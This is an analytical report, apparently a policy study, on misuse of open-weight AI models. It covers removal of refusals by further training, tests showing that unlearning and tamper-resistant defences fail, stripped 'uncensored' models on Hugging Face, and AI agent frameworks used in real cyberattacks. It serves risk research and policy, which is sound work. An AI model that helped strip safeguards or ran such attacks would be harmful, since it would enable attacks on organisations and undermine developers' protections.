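University of Waterloo's *Tests raise fears open AI models could be ‘used at scale’* (2026) calls these leading open-weight models, which is generous because most had eight billion parameters or fewer. Hossain and colleagues also ran preliminary tests on models with 32 and 70 billion parameters, which reached 0.86 to 0.93, so moderate size gives no protection. Kimi K3 is 40 times larger than the 70-billion-parameter model. Altering a model that large takes far more hardware than the newspaper needed, but one well-equipped group could do it and share the result.

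### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

In worst-case testing, a developer acts as an attacker would before releasing a model, removing its refusals, trying to make it as dangerous as possible and measuring the result. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss-120b and published the study in August 2025, on the day it released the weights. OpenAI assumed an attacker with technical skill and at least a million dollars for computing, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch.

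OpenAI trained altered versions of gpt-oss for biology and cybersecurity. For biology, it used problems related to creating threats and taught the model to search the web more effectively. For cybersecurity, it used 264 "capture the flag" exercises, in which the player breaks into a system to find hidden text. It left out AI self-improvement, the other danger its safety framework covers, because it thought gpt-oss was far from a dangerous level.

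Training the model not to refuse cut refusals to almost zero without lowering its scores on general science questions. The table compares the altered models with o3, OpenAI's closed model from that April, and with other open-weight models.

| Test | Altered gpt-oss against o3 | Altered gpt-oss against other open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Practical knowledge that experts rarely write down | One point better | About level with Kimi K2 |
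| Finding errors in laboratory protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek's R1 |
| Free-response questions on biological threats | Worse | No clear difference |
| Troubleshooting unpublished protocols | Worse | Clearly better |
| Four outside biology tests by the non-profit SecureBio | About level on average | Roughly three to five points better than R1 |
| Professional hacking exercises | Worse | Not compared |
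| Five cyber ranges, without hints | Both scored zero | Not compared |

OpenAI reported that the altered model did worse than o3, which is true in its own tests but less clear in SecureBio's. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" level, at which a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's internal safety advisers concluded that the altered model did not reach the High level in biology, chemistry or cybersecurity.

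The comparison with other open-weight models is harder to interpret. OpenAI had not retrained those models or given them the same browsing tools, so it was comparing its own worst case with other companies' ordinary releases. This probably exaggerated how much gpt-oss added to what was already available. When OpenAI tested the released version without browsing, at least one other open-weight model matched or nearly matched it on most of the biology tests.

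The extra training barely improved the model's hacking. The model had no refusals to remove, and web searches turned up something useful only 4% of the time. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as poor time management, trouble with tools and giving up on promising approaches too early. OpenAI estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional exercise to solve 75% of them. That might be practical for someone privately searching published code for flaws, but it would probably deter an attacker who wanted to stay unnoticed on a live network.

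OpenAI acknowledges that it may have underestimated the danger. Its training data were limited, its tools were simple, and it did not try restoring the hazardous text it had filtered out. The name "worst case" is therefore slightly misleading, because a more determined attacker might get more out of the model than OpenAI did.

### How far open-weight models have moved since

OpenAI's reassurance about hacking is out of date. In August 2025 neither gpt-oss nor o3 could complete a fairly simple cyber range without hints. Less than a year later, the open-weight Kimi K3 completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company. The ranges were different, but that probably doesn't explain the whole change.

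Models improved quickly even within the summer of 2026. GLM-5.2 scored 24% on ExploitBench, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, and GLM-5.3 scored more than double that about two months later.

If gpt-oss was weak at hacking because it was unreliable in general, ordinary work on making assistants more reliable would also make later models better at hacking, even if nobody intended it. Moonshot reports that this happened with K3.1 Pro. A worst-case test therefore covers only the model tested, so a developer needs to repeat it for each major release.

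OpenAI had warned that even small open-weight models might reach the High level if progress continued, and that developers should consider the total risk as well as the risk each release adds. Few other developers have reported worst-case tests of their own.

### Leaving hazardous knowledge out

Removing a model's refusals won't give it knowledge it never learned. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by training several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some of them on data filtered to remove text related to biological threats. They then tried to teach the filtered models the missing knowledge.

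The filtered models substantially resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million fragments of text about biological threats. (A step is one round of adjustments to the weights.) Safeguards that developers add after training usually fail within a few hundred steps. The UK AI Security Institute, which took part in the research, says filtering was more than ten times as effective as these later safeguards and did not significantly reduce performance.

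The filtering used less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model, but it removed many harmless documents along with the hazardous ones. Developers of commercial models might be reluctant to accept that loss, particularly if some of the harmless documents contained useful biology.

Casper and colleagues point out that even thousands of training steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. A rough calculation for this ten-thousand-step attack supports their cost estimate. By the usual rule of thumb for training, the attack takes around 1.2 × 10^19 operations, which one modern data-centre chip could do in about nine hours, for less than $30 at $3 an hour. Computing is therefore not much of an obstacle for a model this small. The attacker also needs a large collection of suitable text, and Casper and colleagues say it is unclear how much of an obstacle that is.

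The bigger weakness is that a filtered model can still use information it is given. When O'Brien and colleagues gave one a document containing the answer, such as a textbook or scientific paper, it could still answer questions about biological threats effectively. Someone with a private copy of the model can connect it to a search engine, with no provider monitoring its use.

Filtering may still be useful despite this. Human experts search for information in their own field better than beginners do, because they know what to look for and which results to trust. A model with no background in virology might struggle as a beginner would. Casper and colleagues find this plausible but know of no direct test in large models. Such a test would show whether filtering stops a model from giving expert advice or only makes it run a few more searches first.

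### Why filtering seemed to do little for gpt-oss

OpenAI also filtered the training data for gpt-oss, with less encouraging results. It removed some hazardous material and roughly halved the text from several biology collections. It then compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data it had not reduced in this way. After OpenAI trained both models not to refuse, gpt-oss did about as well in biology as its general ability would predict.

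This conflicts less with the experiments on small models than it might seem. Half of the collection remained, and a large model may learn the same facts from it. The comparison was also between two different models, whereas O'Brien and colleagues trained matching models with and without the filtered text. OpenAI also suggests a more hopeful reading, that if removing the data made little difference, an attacker might not gain much quickly by putting it back, though that would be because the model already had most of the ability.

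Casper and colleagues conclude that the results depend on how a developer filters. They also find that filtering works better for a whole field of science than for a narrow topic. It does little to change simple tendencies, such as whether a model produces toxic language or refuses harmful requests.

Kawin Ethayarajh, who studies applied AI at the University of Chicago, also objects in the Irish Times article that a model with no knowledge of dangerous material could be "naive" and fail to recognise when someone is using it maliciously. This is a drawback on a hosted service, where a model that recognises a bad request can decline it, but it hardly matters on a private copy stripped of its safeguards, which would comply anyway.

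### Unlearning and tamper-resistant training

Developers can't filter the training data of a model they have already trained. They can instead use unlearning methods, which are meant to remove particular knowledge from the finished model, or tamper-resistant training, which is meant to make its safeguards harder to undo with further training. Both would be much cheaper than retraining from scratch, and researchers have proposed dozens of methods.

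So far these methods have mostly failed when other people tested them. Researchers who propose a defence often report that it withstands hostile training on thousands or tens of thousands of examples. But Casper and colleagues say that when outside teams attack the same kinds of defence, the best last several hundred training steps and many fail within dozens. Unlearning seems to hide knowledge more often than it removes it.

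Hossain and colleagues found the same pattern with defences meant to preserve refusals. They applied seven methods to three models, and none of the 21 defended versions resisted the full set of attacks while keeping its abilities. Four of the methods made almost no difference to the two models that already had safety training. Two others reduced the Llama models' scores on the knowledge test from around 40% to below 10%, yet the models still gave harmful answers after an attack.

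A ready-made version of Llama 3 with a defence called TAR did slightly better. TAR lowered the worst harmfulness score by 0.12, but the model scored only about 18% on knowledge, compared with 45% for the undefended model. Most of that drop came from wrong answers, and some from answers in the wrong format. Few people would choose such a model for ordinary work, so its developer would lose most of the benefits of releasing it.

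The defences worked better against a deliberately weakened attack. After the testers tuned one defence, it reduced the harmfulness score of a Qwen3 model from 0.56 to 0.07, but that of a Llama model only from 0.56 to 0.41. Such defences might protect people who weaken a model's safeguards by accident, or stop someone who gives up easily, but they would not stop a skilled group from removing the safeguards and sharing the resulting model with everyone else.

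Another proposal is to teach a model false information about hazardous procedures, so that a copy with its safeguards removed gives instructions that don't work. Casper and colleagues mention this as a possible complement to unlearning, but the false information doesn't yet carry over reliably to differently worded questions. Editing one piece of information can also disturb others.

### Moonshot's test with and without security data

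Moonshot has published a rare comparison of this kind for a very large model. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes Kimi K3.1 Pro as a version of K3 with much more training. During that training, the model became steadily better at exploiting software flaws, although nobody was trying to teach it hacking. Maier reports that Moonshot traced this to security material in some of the general training text and to security tasks in later training exercises. For the public release, Moonshot removed both and kept the general coding material.

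It measured the effect with an unpublished in-house test based on recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the core of the Linux operating system. The model receives the source code and a short hint, and has three attempts to make the target run code that the model chooses. A version trained with the security data solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version solved 81.0%.

Removing the security data had a real but small effect. K3 had solved 33.3% of the same tasks, and the additional training would have raised that score by 57.2 points without the removal. The removal cut that gain by 9.5 points, or about a sixth. It also doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But an attacker can usually choose among many flaws, so a tool that works on four out of five is nearly as useful as one that works on nine out of ten.

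This is probably partly because exploiting software draws on the same skills as writing and repairing it. Timing may matter too. Moonshot started with K3, which already had some hacking ability, whereas O'Brien and colleagues filtered their data before training began. Removing security material before K3 was trained might have had a larger effect, but could also have made the model worse at defending software.

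TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported that the weights are now available for anyone to run. Outsiders can therefore test the released model, as AISI has done, but they can't repeat Moonshot's comparison because they have neither its in-house test nor the version trained with the security data. The published figures also don't show how quickly someone could train the missing skill back in, which matters most for a safeguard meant to survive release.

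Maier suggests that other developers should report the same comparison, which would be worthwhile even when the result is disappointing. Moonshot's figures show that the released model is still very good at writing exploits. If the company had only announced that it had removed hacking data, that fact would have been obscured.

### What works in part

The UK AI Security Institute rated the available techniques in 2025 and concluded that none could guarantee safety, though it describes the ratings as its researchers' best guesses. It considered two techniques especially important: filtering training data, which makes a release less dangerous, and auditing with full access to the model, which measures the danger before the developer decides whether to release it. These auditors can alter the weights as an attacker would.

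Casper and colleagues list 16 open technical problems in five groups. The table sets them beside what each approach can do now.

| Approach | What it can do now | Open problems |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering training data | Keep knowledge of biological threats out of small models | Which harms it suits; how to extend it to more languages, media and larger models; whether dangerous skills can arise from harmless data |
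| Unlearning and tamper-resistant training | Slow down weak attempts to alter a model | How to make forgetting last; how to change a model's beliefs without side effects; how to stop a model from using harmful material that it looks up |
| Testing altered copies | Estimate how dangerous a stripped or retrained model could be | What a common test should include; which alterations represent the worst case; which attacks and defences are worth testing; how to test thousands of models |
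| Technical forms of staged release | Let people use a model while the developer withholds part of it | Whether users could reconstruct the withheld part; how to reduce delays and costs; whether special hardware or encryption is practical |
| Tracing models | Help researchers follow copies and their descendants | How to make watermarks survive alteration; how to trace family trees at scale; how to prove affordably what went into training |

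Only the approaches in the first two rows could limit what a private copy will do. Testing helps a developer decide whether to publish, and tracing helps researchers study what happens afterwards. The technical forms of staged release work only while the developer still holds part of the model or controls where it runs. Some are also far from practical use. Current methods for running a model in encrypted form can handle tens of millions of parameters, but Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion.

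Combining methods might do more than any single one. O'Brien and colleagues found that one unlearning technique could stop a filtered model from using hazardous documents that someone gave it. Filtering and unlearning would then make up for each other's weaknesses, but further training could undo the unlearning. Casper and colleagues say nobody has yet solved that problem.

Much of the evidence comes from overlapping teams. Stephen Casper co-wrote the list of open problems, *Deep Ignorance* and *TamperBench*, and the UK AI Security Institute gave its highest rating to a method its own staff had helped test. The overlap is no reason to dismiss the results, and the institute notes that Anthropic also found that filtering reduced harmful abilities while preserving useful ones. But the most promising experiment used models hundreds of times smaller than Kimi K3. Someone would need to repeat it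 at a much larger scale before a developer could rely on filtering to make a frontier model safe to publish.

Developers have little commercial reason to pay for experiments in filtering training data. A developer may discover filtering mistakes only at the end of a long training run, and might then have to start again. A model with less knowledge may also lose customers to one with more. Casper and colleagues think private companies currently have limited incentives to develop lasting safeguards. Some companies also use licence terms or technical obstacles that discourage outside researchers from testing their models in good faith.

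## Does wider availability lead to more misuse?

Anyone can download a model that writes working exploits, and a determined user can remove any refusals it has. Whether people do more harm as a result depends on whether criminals use AI, whether they use open-weight models in particular, and whether they could have done the same harm without them. News reports often treat these as one question.

There is now plenty of evidence that criminals and state groups use AI for hacking, and investigators have identified an open-weight model in a few cases. There is little direct evidence of what those attackers would have done otherwise. There is even less public evidence on terrorism and biological weapons.

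### The rise in attacks since September 2026

On 24 November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted cyberattacks since September, according to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*. Organisations in several sectors had reported attacks using "agentic offensive frameworks", programs that direct one or more AI models through the stages of a break-in. People originally built these frameworks to test their own defences. The agency said attackers' costs had fallen, largely because they could combine the frameworks with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". It therefore blames illicitly resold access as well as open weights, and gives no figures for either.

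Three weeks earlier, the same agency had sounded less certain. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reported that software companies were finding and fixing far more flaws than before, but that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation. The two statements are compatible because the attacks reported on 24 November exploited old weaknesses, such as forgotten keys and unprotected interfaces. Such attacks could multiply even if attackers made little use of newly found flaws.

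Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches through unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). That is roughly eight times the daily rate in the spring. Many of the breaches are thought to involve AI, but the count also includes breaches that don't, and an attack on one shared supplier could produce several reports.

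The US government issued its own warning on 5 December, the FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), which describes campaigns since at least October against organisations around the world, including governments and police forces. Skinner (2026) points out in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* that the bureau named no victims or culprits, and adds that the US cybersecurity agency had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools. Officials blamed technical faults for most of the large American computer outages in the preceding weeks, so those outages are poor evidence of a wave of attacks.

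These sources are good evidence that criminals and governments use AI to attack computers, but neither the FBI nor the British agency identified a model in its warning. Both named ARTEX, an attack framework that can work with whichever model its user chooses.

### Cases where investigators identified the model

Vapor Panda, a Chinese state-backed group, ran the best-documented campaign. CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) reports that the group used ARTEX with DeepSeek and another commercial model. From 17 October, the group targeted more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries, including foreign ministries and telephone companies.

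Estimates of the damage vary widely. Kapko's *China-backed threat group used agentic AI pentesting tool* (2026) reports that, according to the security company CrowdStrike, about 70% of the targets showed signs of a successful break-in. That is about 140 organisations in 11 days, including cases in which CrowdStrike had only moderate confidence. The Hacker News' *Chinese Hackers Use AI-Powered ARTEX to Target Over 200 Organizations Worldwide* (2026) reports that investigators confirmed further activity by the attackers inside the networks of only nine organisations.

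Investigators also identified models used in a series of attacks on South Korean finance, where seven institutions disclosed breaches in late September and early October. The security engineer Vehent (2026), citing the Korean broadcaster SBS, reports in *Agentic attackers are ramping up without frontier models* that ARTEX's operators mainly used DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, with Z.ai's GLM-5.3 and xAI's Grok 4.6 in supporting roles. V4.1-Flash and GLM-5.3 are open-weight, and GLM-5.3's weights had been public for only about a month.

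| Evidence | What it covers | Does it identify the model? |
|---|---|---|
| British warning, November | AI-assisted attacks in several sectors | No; it mentions open models and resold access in general |
| Japanese breach reports, October | Breaches through unauthorised access, whatever the cause | No |
| FBI warning, December | Campaigns since at least October | No; it names ARTEX |
| CrowdStrike on Vapor Panda, October | More than 200 targets | Partly; DeepSeek and an unidentified commercial model |
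| Reports on South Korean finance, October | Seven institutions | Yes; DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, GLM-5.3 and Grok 4.6 |

Identifying an open-weight model doesn't show that the attackers ran a private copy. DeepSeek also sells access to its models, and the published evidence does not establish which option the attackers used. Vehent nonetheless treats these attacks as beyond any provider's control. In one Vapor Panda break-in, the planning agents alone processed about 1.4 billion fragments of text, according to The Hacker News. A provider watching for misuse might well have noticed that much traffic.

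Vehent describes two older cases in which it is clearer how the attackers ran the models. In June 2025 Google found malware from APT28, a Russian state group, that requested commands from an open-weight Qwen model through Hugging Face's API. Hugging Face could in principle have cut the group off. Google has also seen a China-linked group break into victims' cloud systems and run open-weight models there. The second case comes closest to the private misuse that critics of open weights fear.

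### What closed developers see

Closed models appear often in reports of misuse, partly because their developers write many of those reports. In October 2026 OpenAI said it had banned accounts behind Russian and Iranian influence campaigns (The Record, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, 2026). The Russian operators ran a front research centre in Latin America and used ChatGPT to fake leaked documents. Some of their claims spread far enough to draw official denials. The Iranian operators' AI-written social media comments attracted little attention.

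Anthropic's 2026 threat report describes more cases, including the attacks made with a customer's stolen API key. Anthropic had earlier shut down a Chinese state-sponsored hacking campaign that ran 80 to 90% autonomously. OpenAI said it had disrupted more than forty malicious networks by October 2025.

So controlled access doesn't prevent misuse. But we can't tell from these reports whether criminals prefer closed models, because developers can search their own logs but can't monitor copies that other people have downloaded. The resulting bias can be large. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 attackers use closed models and another 1,000 use private copies. Closed developers detect and report 20% of the attackers on their services, and outside investigators identify the model in 2% of the remaining cases. The reports would then include 216 attackers who used closed models and only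 20 who used private copies, even though the two groups are the same size.

| Route | Attackers | Found by the developer | Found by investigators | In the public record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed model | 1,000 | 200 | 16 | 216 |
| Private copy | 1,000 | 0 | 20 | 20 |

The public record would contain almost eleven times as many cases involving closed models as cases involving private copies of open-weight models, even though equal numbers of attackers used each. If attackers then moved from closed models to private copies, reported misuse would fall even if actual misuse stayed the same.

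Private copies sometimes leave traces. Police can seize a computer with the model and its conversations still on it. CrowdStrike identified ARTEX in the South Korean attacks by recovering configuration files and session histories from the operators' systems. Evidence like this is more likely to come from careless attackers, so the known cases may not be typical.

Security companies and governments can correct some of the bias because they investigate victims as well as accounts. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) covers misuse of Google's Gemini and other companies' tools. According to Arghire's *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says* (2026), the group reported in November that state hackers and criminals were increasingly adopting generative AI, including frameworks that coordinate several agents.

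But investigators' counts also depend on which attacks they have learned to recognise. CrowdStrike, which sells protection against attacks by AI agents, saw about 45 of them in September and had seen 126 in October when Kapko wrote on the 30th. Some of that increase may have come from better detection, since investigators had only recently begun learning to recognise ARTEX. An almost threefold rise in a month is still hard to explain by detection alone, particularly since British officials also saw a rise over the same period.

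### Would the attackers have managed anyway?

Defenders of open weights can cite the British warning in support. The NCSC said that the attackers targeted no new weaknesses and that the frameworks' tools gave them nothing a typical attacker didn't already have. It also thought ordinary good practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. Vapor Panda had been active since at least 2021, so it knew how to break into organisations before it had AI agents.

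The strongest evidence on the other side is about scale. CrowdStrike told Kapko that a person at a keyboard typically issues up to 40 commands an hour, whereas ARTEX could exceed 1,500. The Hacker News quotes the company's view that such tools let "a small team" pursue more targets than it could by hand. A group that could already break into any one of 200 organisations does much more damage if it can attack them all in the same fortnight.

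This fits the longer assessment by Britain's NCSC, *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), in which the agency expects AI to increase attackers' speed, scale and efficiency without changing their goals much. Townsend's *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* (2026) reports that Google's researchers have also warned about attackers with fewer resources. Those attackers have the most to gain from AI, because a state agency can hire more people instead.

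All of this concerns the effect of AI in general. The marginal risk of open weights is only the part of that effect that attackers could not have obtained from closed models. Suppose a group has a fixed amount of time and breaks into 70% of the organisations it attacks. The first two rows below are invented, and the third roughly matches CrowdStrike's higher estimate for Vapor Panda.

| What the group can use | Organisations attacked | Successful break-ins |
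|---|---|---|
| No AI | 20 | 14 |
| Closed models only, with refusals and bans slowing it down | 120 | 84 |
| Open-weight and closed models | 200 | 140 |

In this example, AI accounts for 126 of the 140 break-ins and open weights for 56. Open weights would account for almost none if refusals and bans on closed services barely slowed the group, and for nearly all 126 if those measures stopped it almost completely.

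The real figures are unknown, but the speed of these attacks should make people cautious about relying on bans. The criminals with the stolen Anthropic key used it for about three weeks, longer than the 11 days Vapor Panda took to attack its 200 targets. But a closed service can refuse a request immediately, and resold access may be expensive or unreliable. British officials evidently think criminals find both open models and resold access useful.

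The timing of the increase doesn't establish its cause either. The ARTEX framework appeared in July 2026 and attackers were misusing it by August, while Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights in late July and Z.ai published GLM-5.3's in late August. A rise that began in September could reflect the framework, the models or both. Earlier open-weight models were probably good enough for some of this work, since the South Korean attacks mostly exploited a kind of access-control flaw that security engineers have reported for twenty years.

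Vehent calls the models used in those attacks mid-tier and says the attackers didn't need frontier models or previously unknown flaws. "Mid-tier" may understate the ability of V4.1-Flash, which beat Kimi K3.1 Pro on Moonshot's exploit test. But if Vehent is right that the attacks didn't require the best models, the months-long lag of open-weight models behind closed ones offers little protection against such attacks.

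ARTEX kept spreading after the code-sharing site GitHub stopped hosting it on 8 October. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) reports that 8,427 ARTEX control panels were exposed on the internet between June and late November, and that 7,596 of them (90%) first appeared after the removal. Some belonged to researchers and security testers, many of whom may have been attracted by news coverage, so the figure measures the tool's spread, not the number of attacks. Model weights are much larger than a program like ARTEX and harder to run, so they may spread more slowly.

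### Terrorist plots

Tech Against Terrorism, which ran the terrorism benchmark, also keeps a tracker of publicly known cases where terrorists, violent extremists or people planning mass killings used AI as an "operational assistant". This definition excludes AI-made propaganda on its own but includes mass killings with no clear political motive. By July 2026 the tracker had recorded more than 30 cases, involving at least 11 AI tools and linked to more than 70 deaths, according to Deutscher Präventionstag (2026), a German crime-prevention organisation.

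The tracker shows that people planning violence use AI. Its headline totals don't separate open-weight models from closed ones, so they can't show whether open release has made such violence more common. The eleven tools may also run on fewer than eleven models, because several chatbots and apps can share one.

The death toll "linked to" AI includes people who died in attacks where AI played some part in the preparation. Some or all of those attacks might have happened without it. An attacker who asks a chatbot about opening hours and one who gets help building a bomb could both have used an operational assistant, but the help matters much more in the second case.

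The total may also be too low. Many cases become public only through arrests and trials, months or years after the conversations, and investigators may not look for a model on a suspect's computer. They are more likely to learn about a plot that involved a commercial chatbot, because the company may have kept the conversation and can report it. This record therefore probably has the same detection bias as the record of cyberattacks.

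### Trials with novices in biology

Biology has no comparable record of attacks, so researchers have run experiments instead. In an uplift trial, one group works on a task with AI and a control group does the same task without AI, usually with internet access. Comparing the groups directly measures the difference the AI made, which can't be done from a list of incidents.

An early example is OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024). OpenAI asked 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students written questions about the stages of creating a biological threat. Half of each group could use only the internet, and the other half could also use GPT-4. The biologists with GPT-4 scored an average of 0.88 points higher for accuracy on a ten-point scale than those without it, and the students with GPT-4 scored 0.25 points higher. Neither difference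 was statistically significant, so chance could explain both.

Later models helped much more with written work. In a small controlled trial reported in Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, participants drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet averaged 25%, and those with Opus 4 averaged 63%. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices without it across eight sets of computer-based biology problems. Four of the sets had scores from experts who had only the internet, and novices with AI beat those experts on three.

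Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly assigned 153 novices to carry out tasks in a real laboratory with or without AI over the summer of 2025. Together, the tasks modelled producing a virus from its genetic code. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it.

This is the best evidence that knowing what to do is only part of the problem, and it supports the sceptics who think a lack of practical skill held back groups like al-Qaeda. But so few people finished in either group that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The AI group did slightly better on four of the five tasks. For example, 69% succeeded in growing cells with AI, compared with 55% without it. Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made novices about 1.4 times as likely to succeed on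 a typical task, but the plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have slightly reduced their chances or more than doubled them.

The laboratory trial also used models from mid-2025, and people can now download considerably stronger ones, such as Kimi K3.1 Pro. Their extra ability may or may not help at a laboratory bench. Someone could test this by repeating the trial under close supervision, giving one group a current open-weight model with its refusals removed and another group a closed model with its safeguards in place. The difference between the groups' results would be the uplift from open release.

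Even that would apply only to people like the participants. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* separates six things that affect what an attacker can do: technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Volunteers working for one summer in a laboratory somebody else has equipped resemble only some kinds of attacker. A lone amateur would also have to find the equipment and materials, which would make the task harder. A trained biologist with two years to spare would have a better chance, and might benefit from AI in different ways.

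The taxonomy also quotes the AI researcher David Krueger, who told Canadian MPs that current tests can show that a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". A trial that finds no effect doesn't quite prove safety, but a large trial can put an upper limit on the likely size of any effect. The laboratory trial's results would still be compatible with an effect large enough to worry about.

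### What would count as evidence

In October 2026, Stephen Casper and three co-authors published a Belfer Center study of how mistakes by developers, distributors and governments might contribute to a first major AI-enabled terrorist attack. The study includes two hypothetical scenarios and nine falsifiable predictions. Recording predictions in advance is useful because after an attack, people on both sides will be tempted to say that it confirms what they already thought.

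Take, as an illustration, the claim that an open-weight model will play an essential part in such an attack. To test it, investigators would need to establish several facts that today's incident reports usually leave out:

- which model the attackers used, including the version and any changes to it
- whether they ran a private copy, used an inference provider or went through the developer's own service
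- what the model contributed, and whether they could have got the same help elsewhere in time
- whether they tried other models first, and what happened when they did

The last item could be the most revealing. If records showed that an attacker had failed with a closed model and succeeded with an open-weight model whose safeguards had been removed, that would be strong evidence that open release made a difference. An attack planned through a stolen account on a closed service would be evidence that open weights weren't necessary, but not that they are harmless. If the attacker used an open-weight model only to translate messages, the headline "AI-enabled attack" would be little evidence either way.

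A single major attack could disprove a prediction about how the first will happen, but it couldn't show how often such attacks occur or how much open weights raise the rate. Routine records from police forces and security companies would help more. If they recorded which model an attacker used and how the attacker accessed it when they could identify them, and published how often they could not, later counts would at least show whether attackers were moving to open weights.

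## Could common rules reach models that anyone can copy?

Nobody knows yet how much harm open weights add. If governments decided that some models were too dangerous to publish without lasting safeguards, their rule would have to bind every developer able to build such a model. For models already in circulation, governments would have to work through the companies that store the files or run them for customers.

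### When a rule binds only some developers

A capability becomes available without safeguards when the first capable developer outside the rules publishes it. So the lag that matters is the shortest one among the developers who remain free to publish:

time gained = shortest lag among unbound developers − shortest lag among all developers

Raschka's figures for 3 December 2026 give a rough illustration. China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the closed frontier, and the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

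| Whom the rule binds | Best model still published | Lag | Time gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days | None |
| American developers only | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days | None |
| Chinese developers only | Amazon Ergo | 177 days | 84 days, or about three months |
| Both | The best from any other country | At least 177 days | At least 84 days |

This assumes that the rule took effect before any of these models came out, that every bound developer obeyed it, and that nobody stole or leaked the weights. It also assumes that no developer outside the two countries has a better open-weight model than Ergo, and that the unbound developers would have carried on as before. The last assumption is doubtful because American companies might have hurried to serve customers who could no longer get new Chinese models. The figures measure general ability, so the gain for hacking or biology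 could be quite different.

Counting from release dates gives a somewhat larger gain. Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Claude Fable 5.1 after 64 days. If an American developer had taken 175 days to match it, as Ergo did with an earlier Claude model, that level of ability would have become public around 23 February 2027 instead of 4 November 2026, a delay of 111 days.

On either count, a ban on American releases, which is the rule Washington could most easily impose, would gain no time, and a rule that would gain time requires Beijing's cooperation. Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. The illustration gives a fairly good reason for that decision, since a ban on American releases would have hurt American researchers and companies somewhat without delaying what attackers could get. But the country with the leading open models can change. When Meta,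 an American company, published Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, the model was only 71 days behind the closed frontier. China's DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind when it came out the following January.

### Platforms that store the files

Once weights are public, the platforms that distribute the model and the companies that deploy it have to take over identity checks and monitoring from the developer. Tse and colleagues call these the main remaining means of control. Hugging Face, the best-known platform, has a patchy record so far.

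In July 2026 Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 stripped models, with tags such as "uncensored". *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), an article for the news site Transformer, describes how the platform has dealt with them. Hugging Face's content policy prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. A stripped model may do all of these on request without having been designed to, so it isn't clear whether the policy covers stripped models in general.

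In early October Hugging Face took down a stripped copy of GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for offensive hacking. Another stripped copy from the same uploader stayed up. Its name didn't mention attacks, and users had to accept conditions before downloading it. The uploader claims this copy refuses only 7.5% of harmful requests. Other models openly marketed for attacks also stayed up, and Hugging Face did not respond when Stokel-Walker asked why it had removed one and not the rest.

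A rule about what a model is designed for is easy to evade, because an uploader can change the description and leave the file alone. A rule based on testing how the file behaves would be harder to evade. Hugging Face could require proof of identity before anyone downloads a highly capable model that complies with most harmful requests. But Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released by Moonshot, refused none of the UK AI Security Institute's hacking tasks, so a consistent test would restrict the original as well as copies stripped of their safeguards. Hugging Face would then overrule a major developer's release decision, which is a much bigger step than deleting an anonymous upload.

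Removing stripped copies would mostly stop people who can't make their own. Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but that this is different from offering such models to everyone. Removing them would not stop a skilled group or anyone who already has a copy, and other platforms, such as China's ModelScope, would not have to do the same. File size is only a modest obstacle to passing copies on privately. Kimi K3's weights are about 1.5 terabytes, which would take roughly 33 hours to download on a 100-megabit home connection.

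Taking down models that don't refuse would also affect legitimate users, such as security teams, which have uses for them. The developer of one tool for removing refusals told Stokel-Walker that it merely turns a model into "an answering machine". Andrew Arditi, whose research helped lay the foundations for the technique, said he felt "a bit torn" about whether platforms should host the modified models.

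Nvidia announced in September that it would buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *Nvidia is buying AI startup that was hacked by OpenAI models* (2026). This could make Hugging Face easier to regulate, because Nvidia is a large American company that needs the government's goodwill and has already signed the White House accord. But Nvidia also has a commercial reason to keep downloads easy, since people who download models need chips to run them. Just Security reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said excellent open models "should be used".

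### Companies that run models for customers

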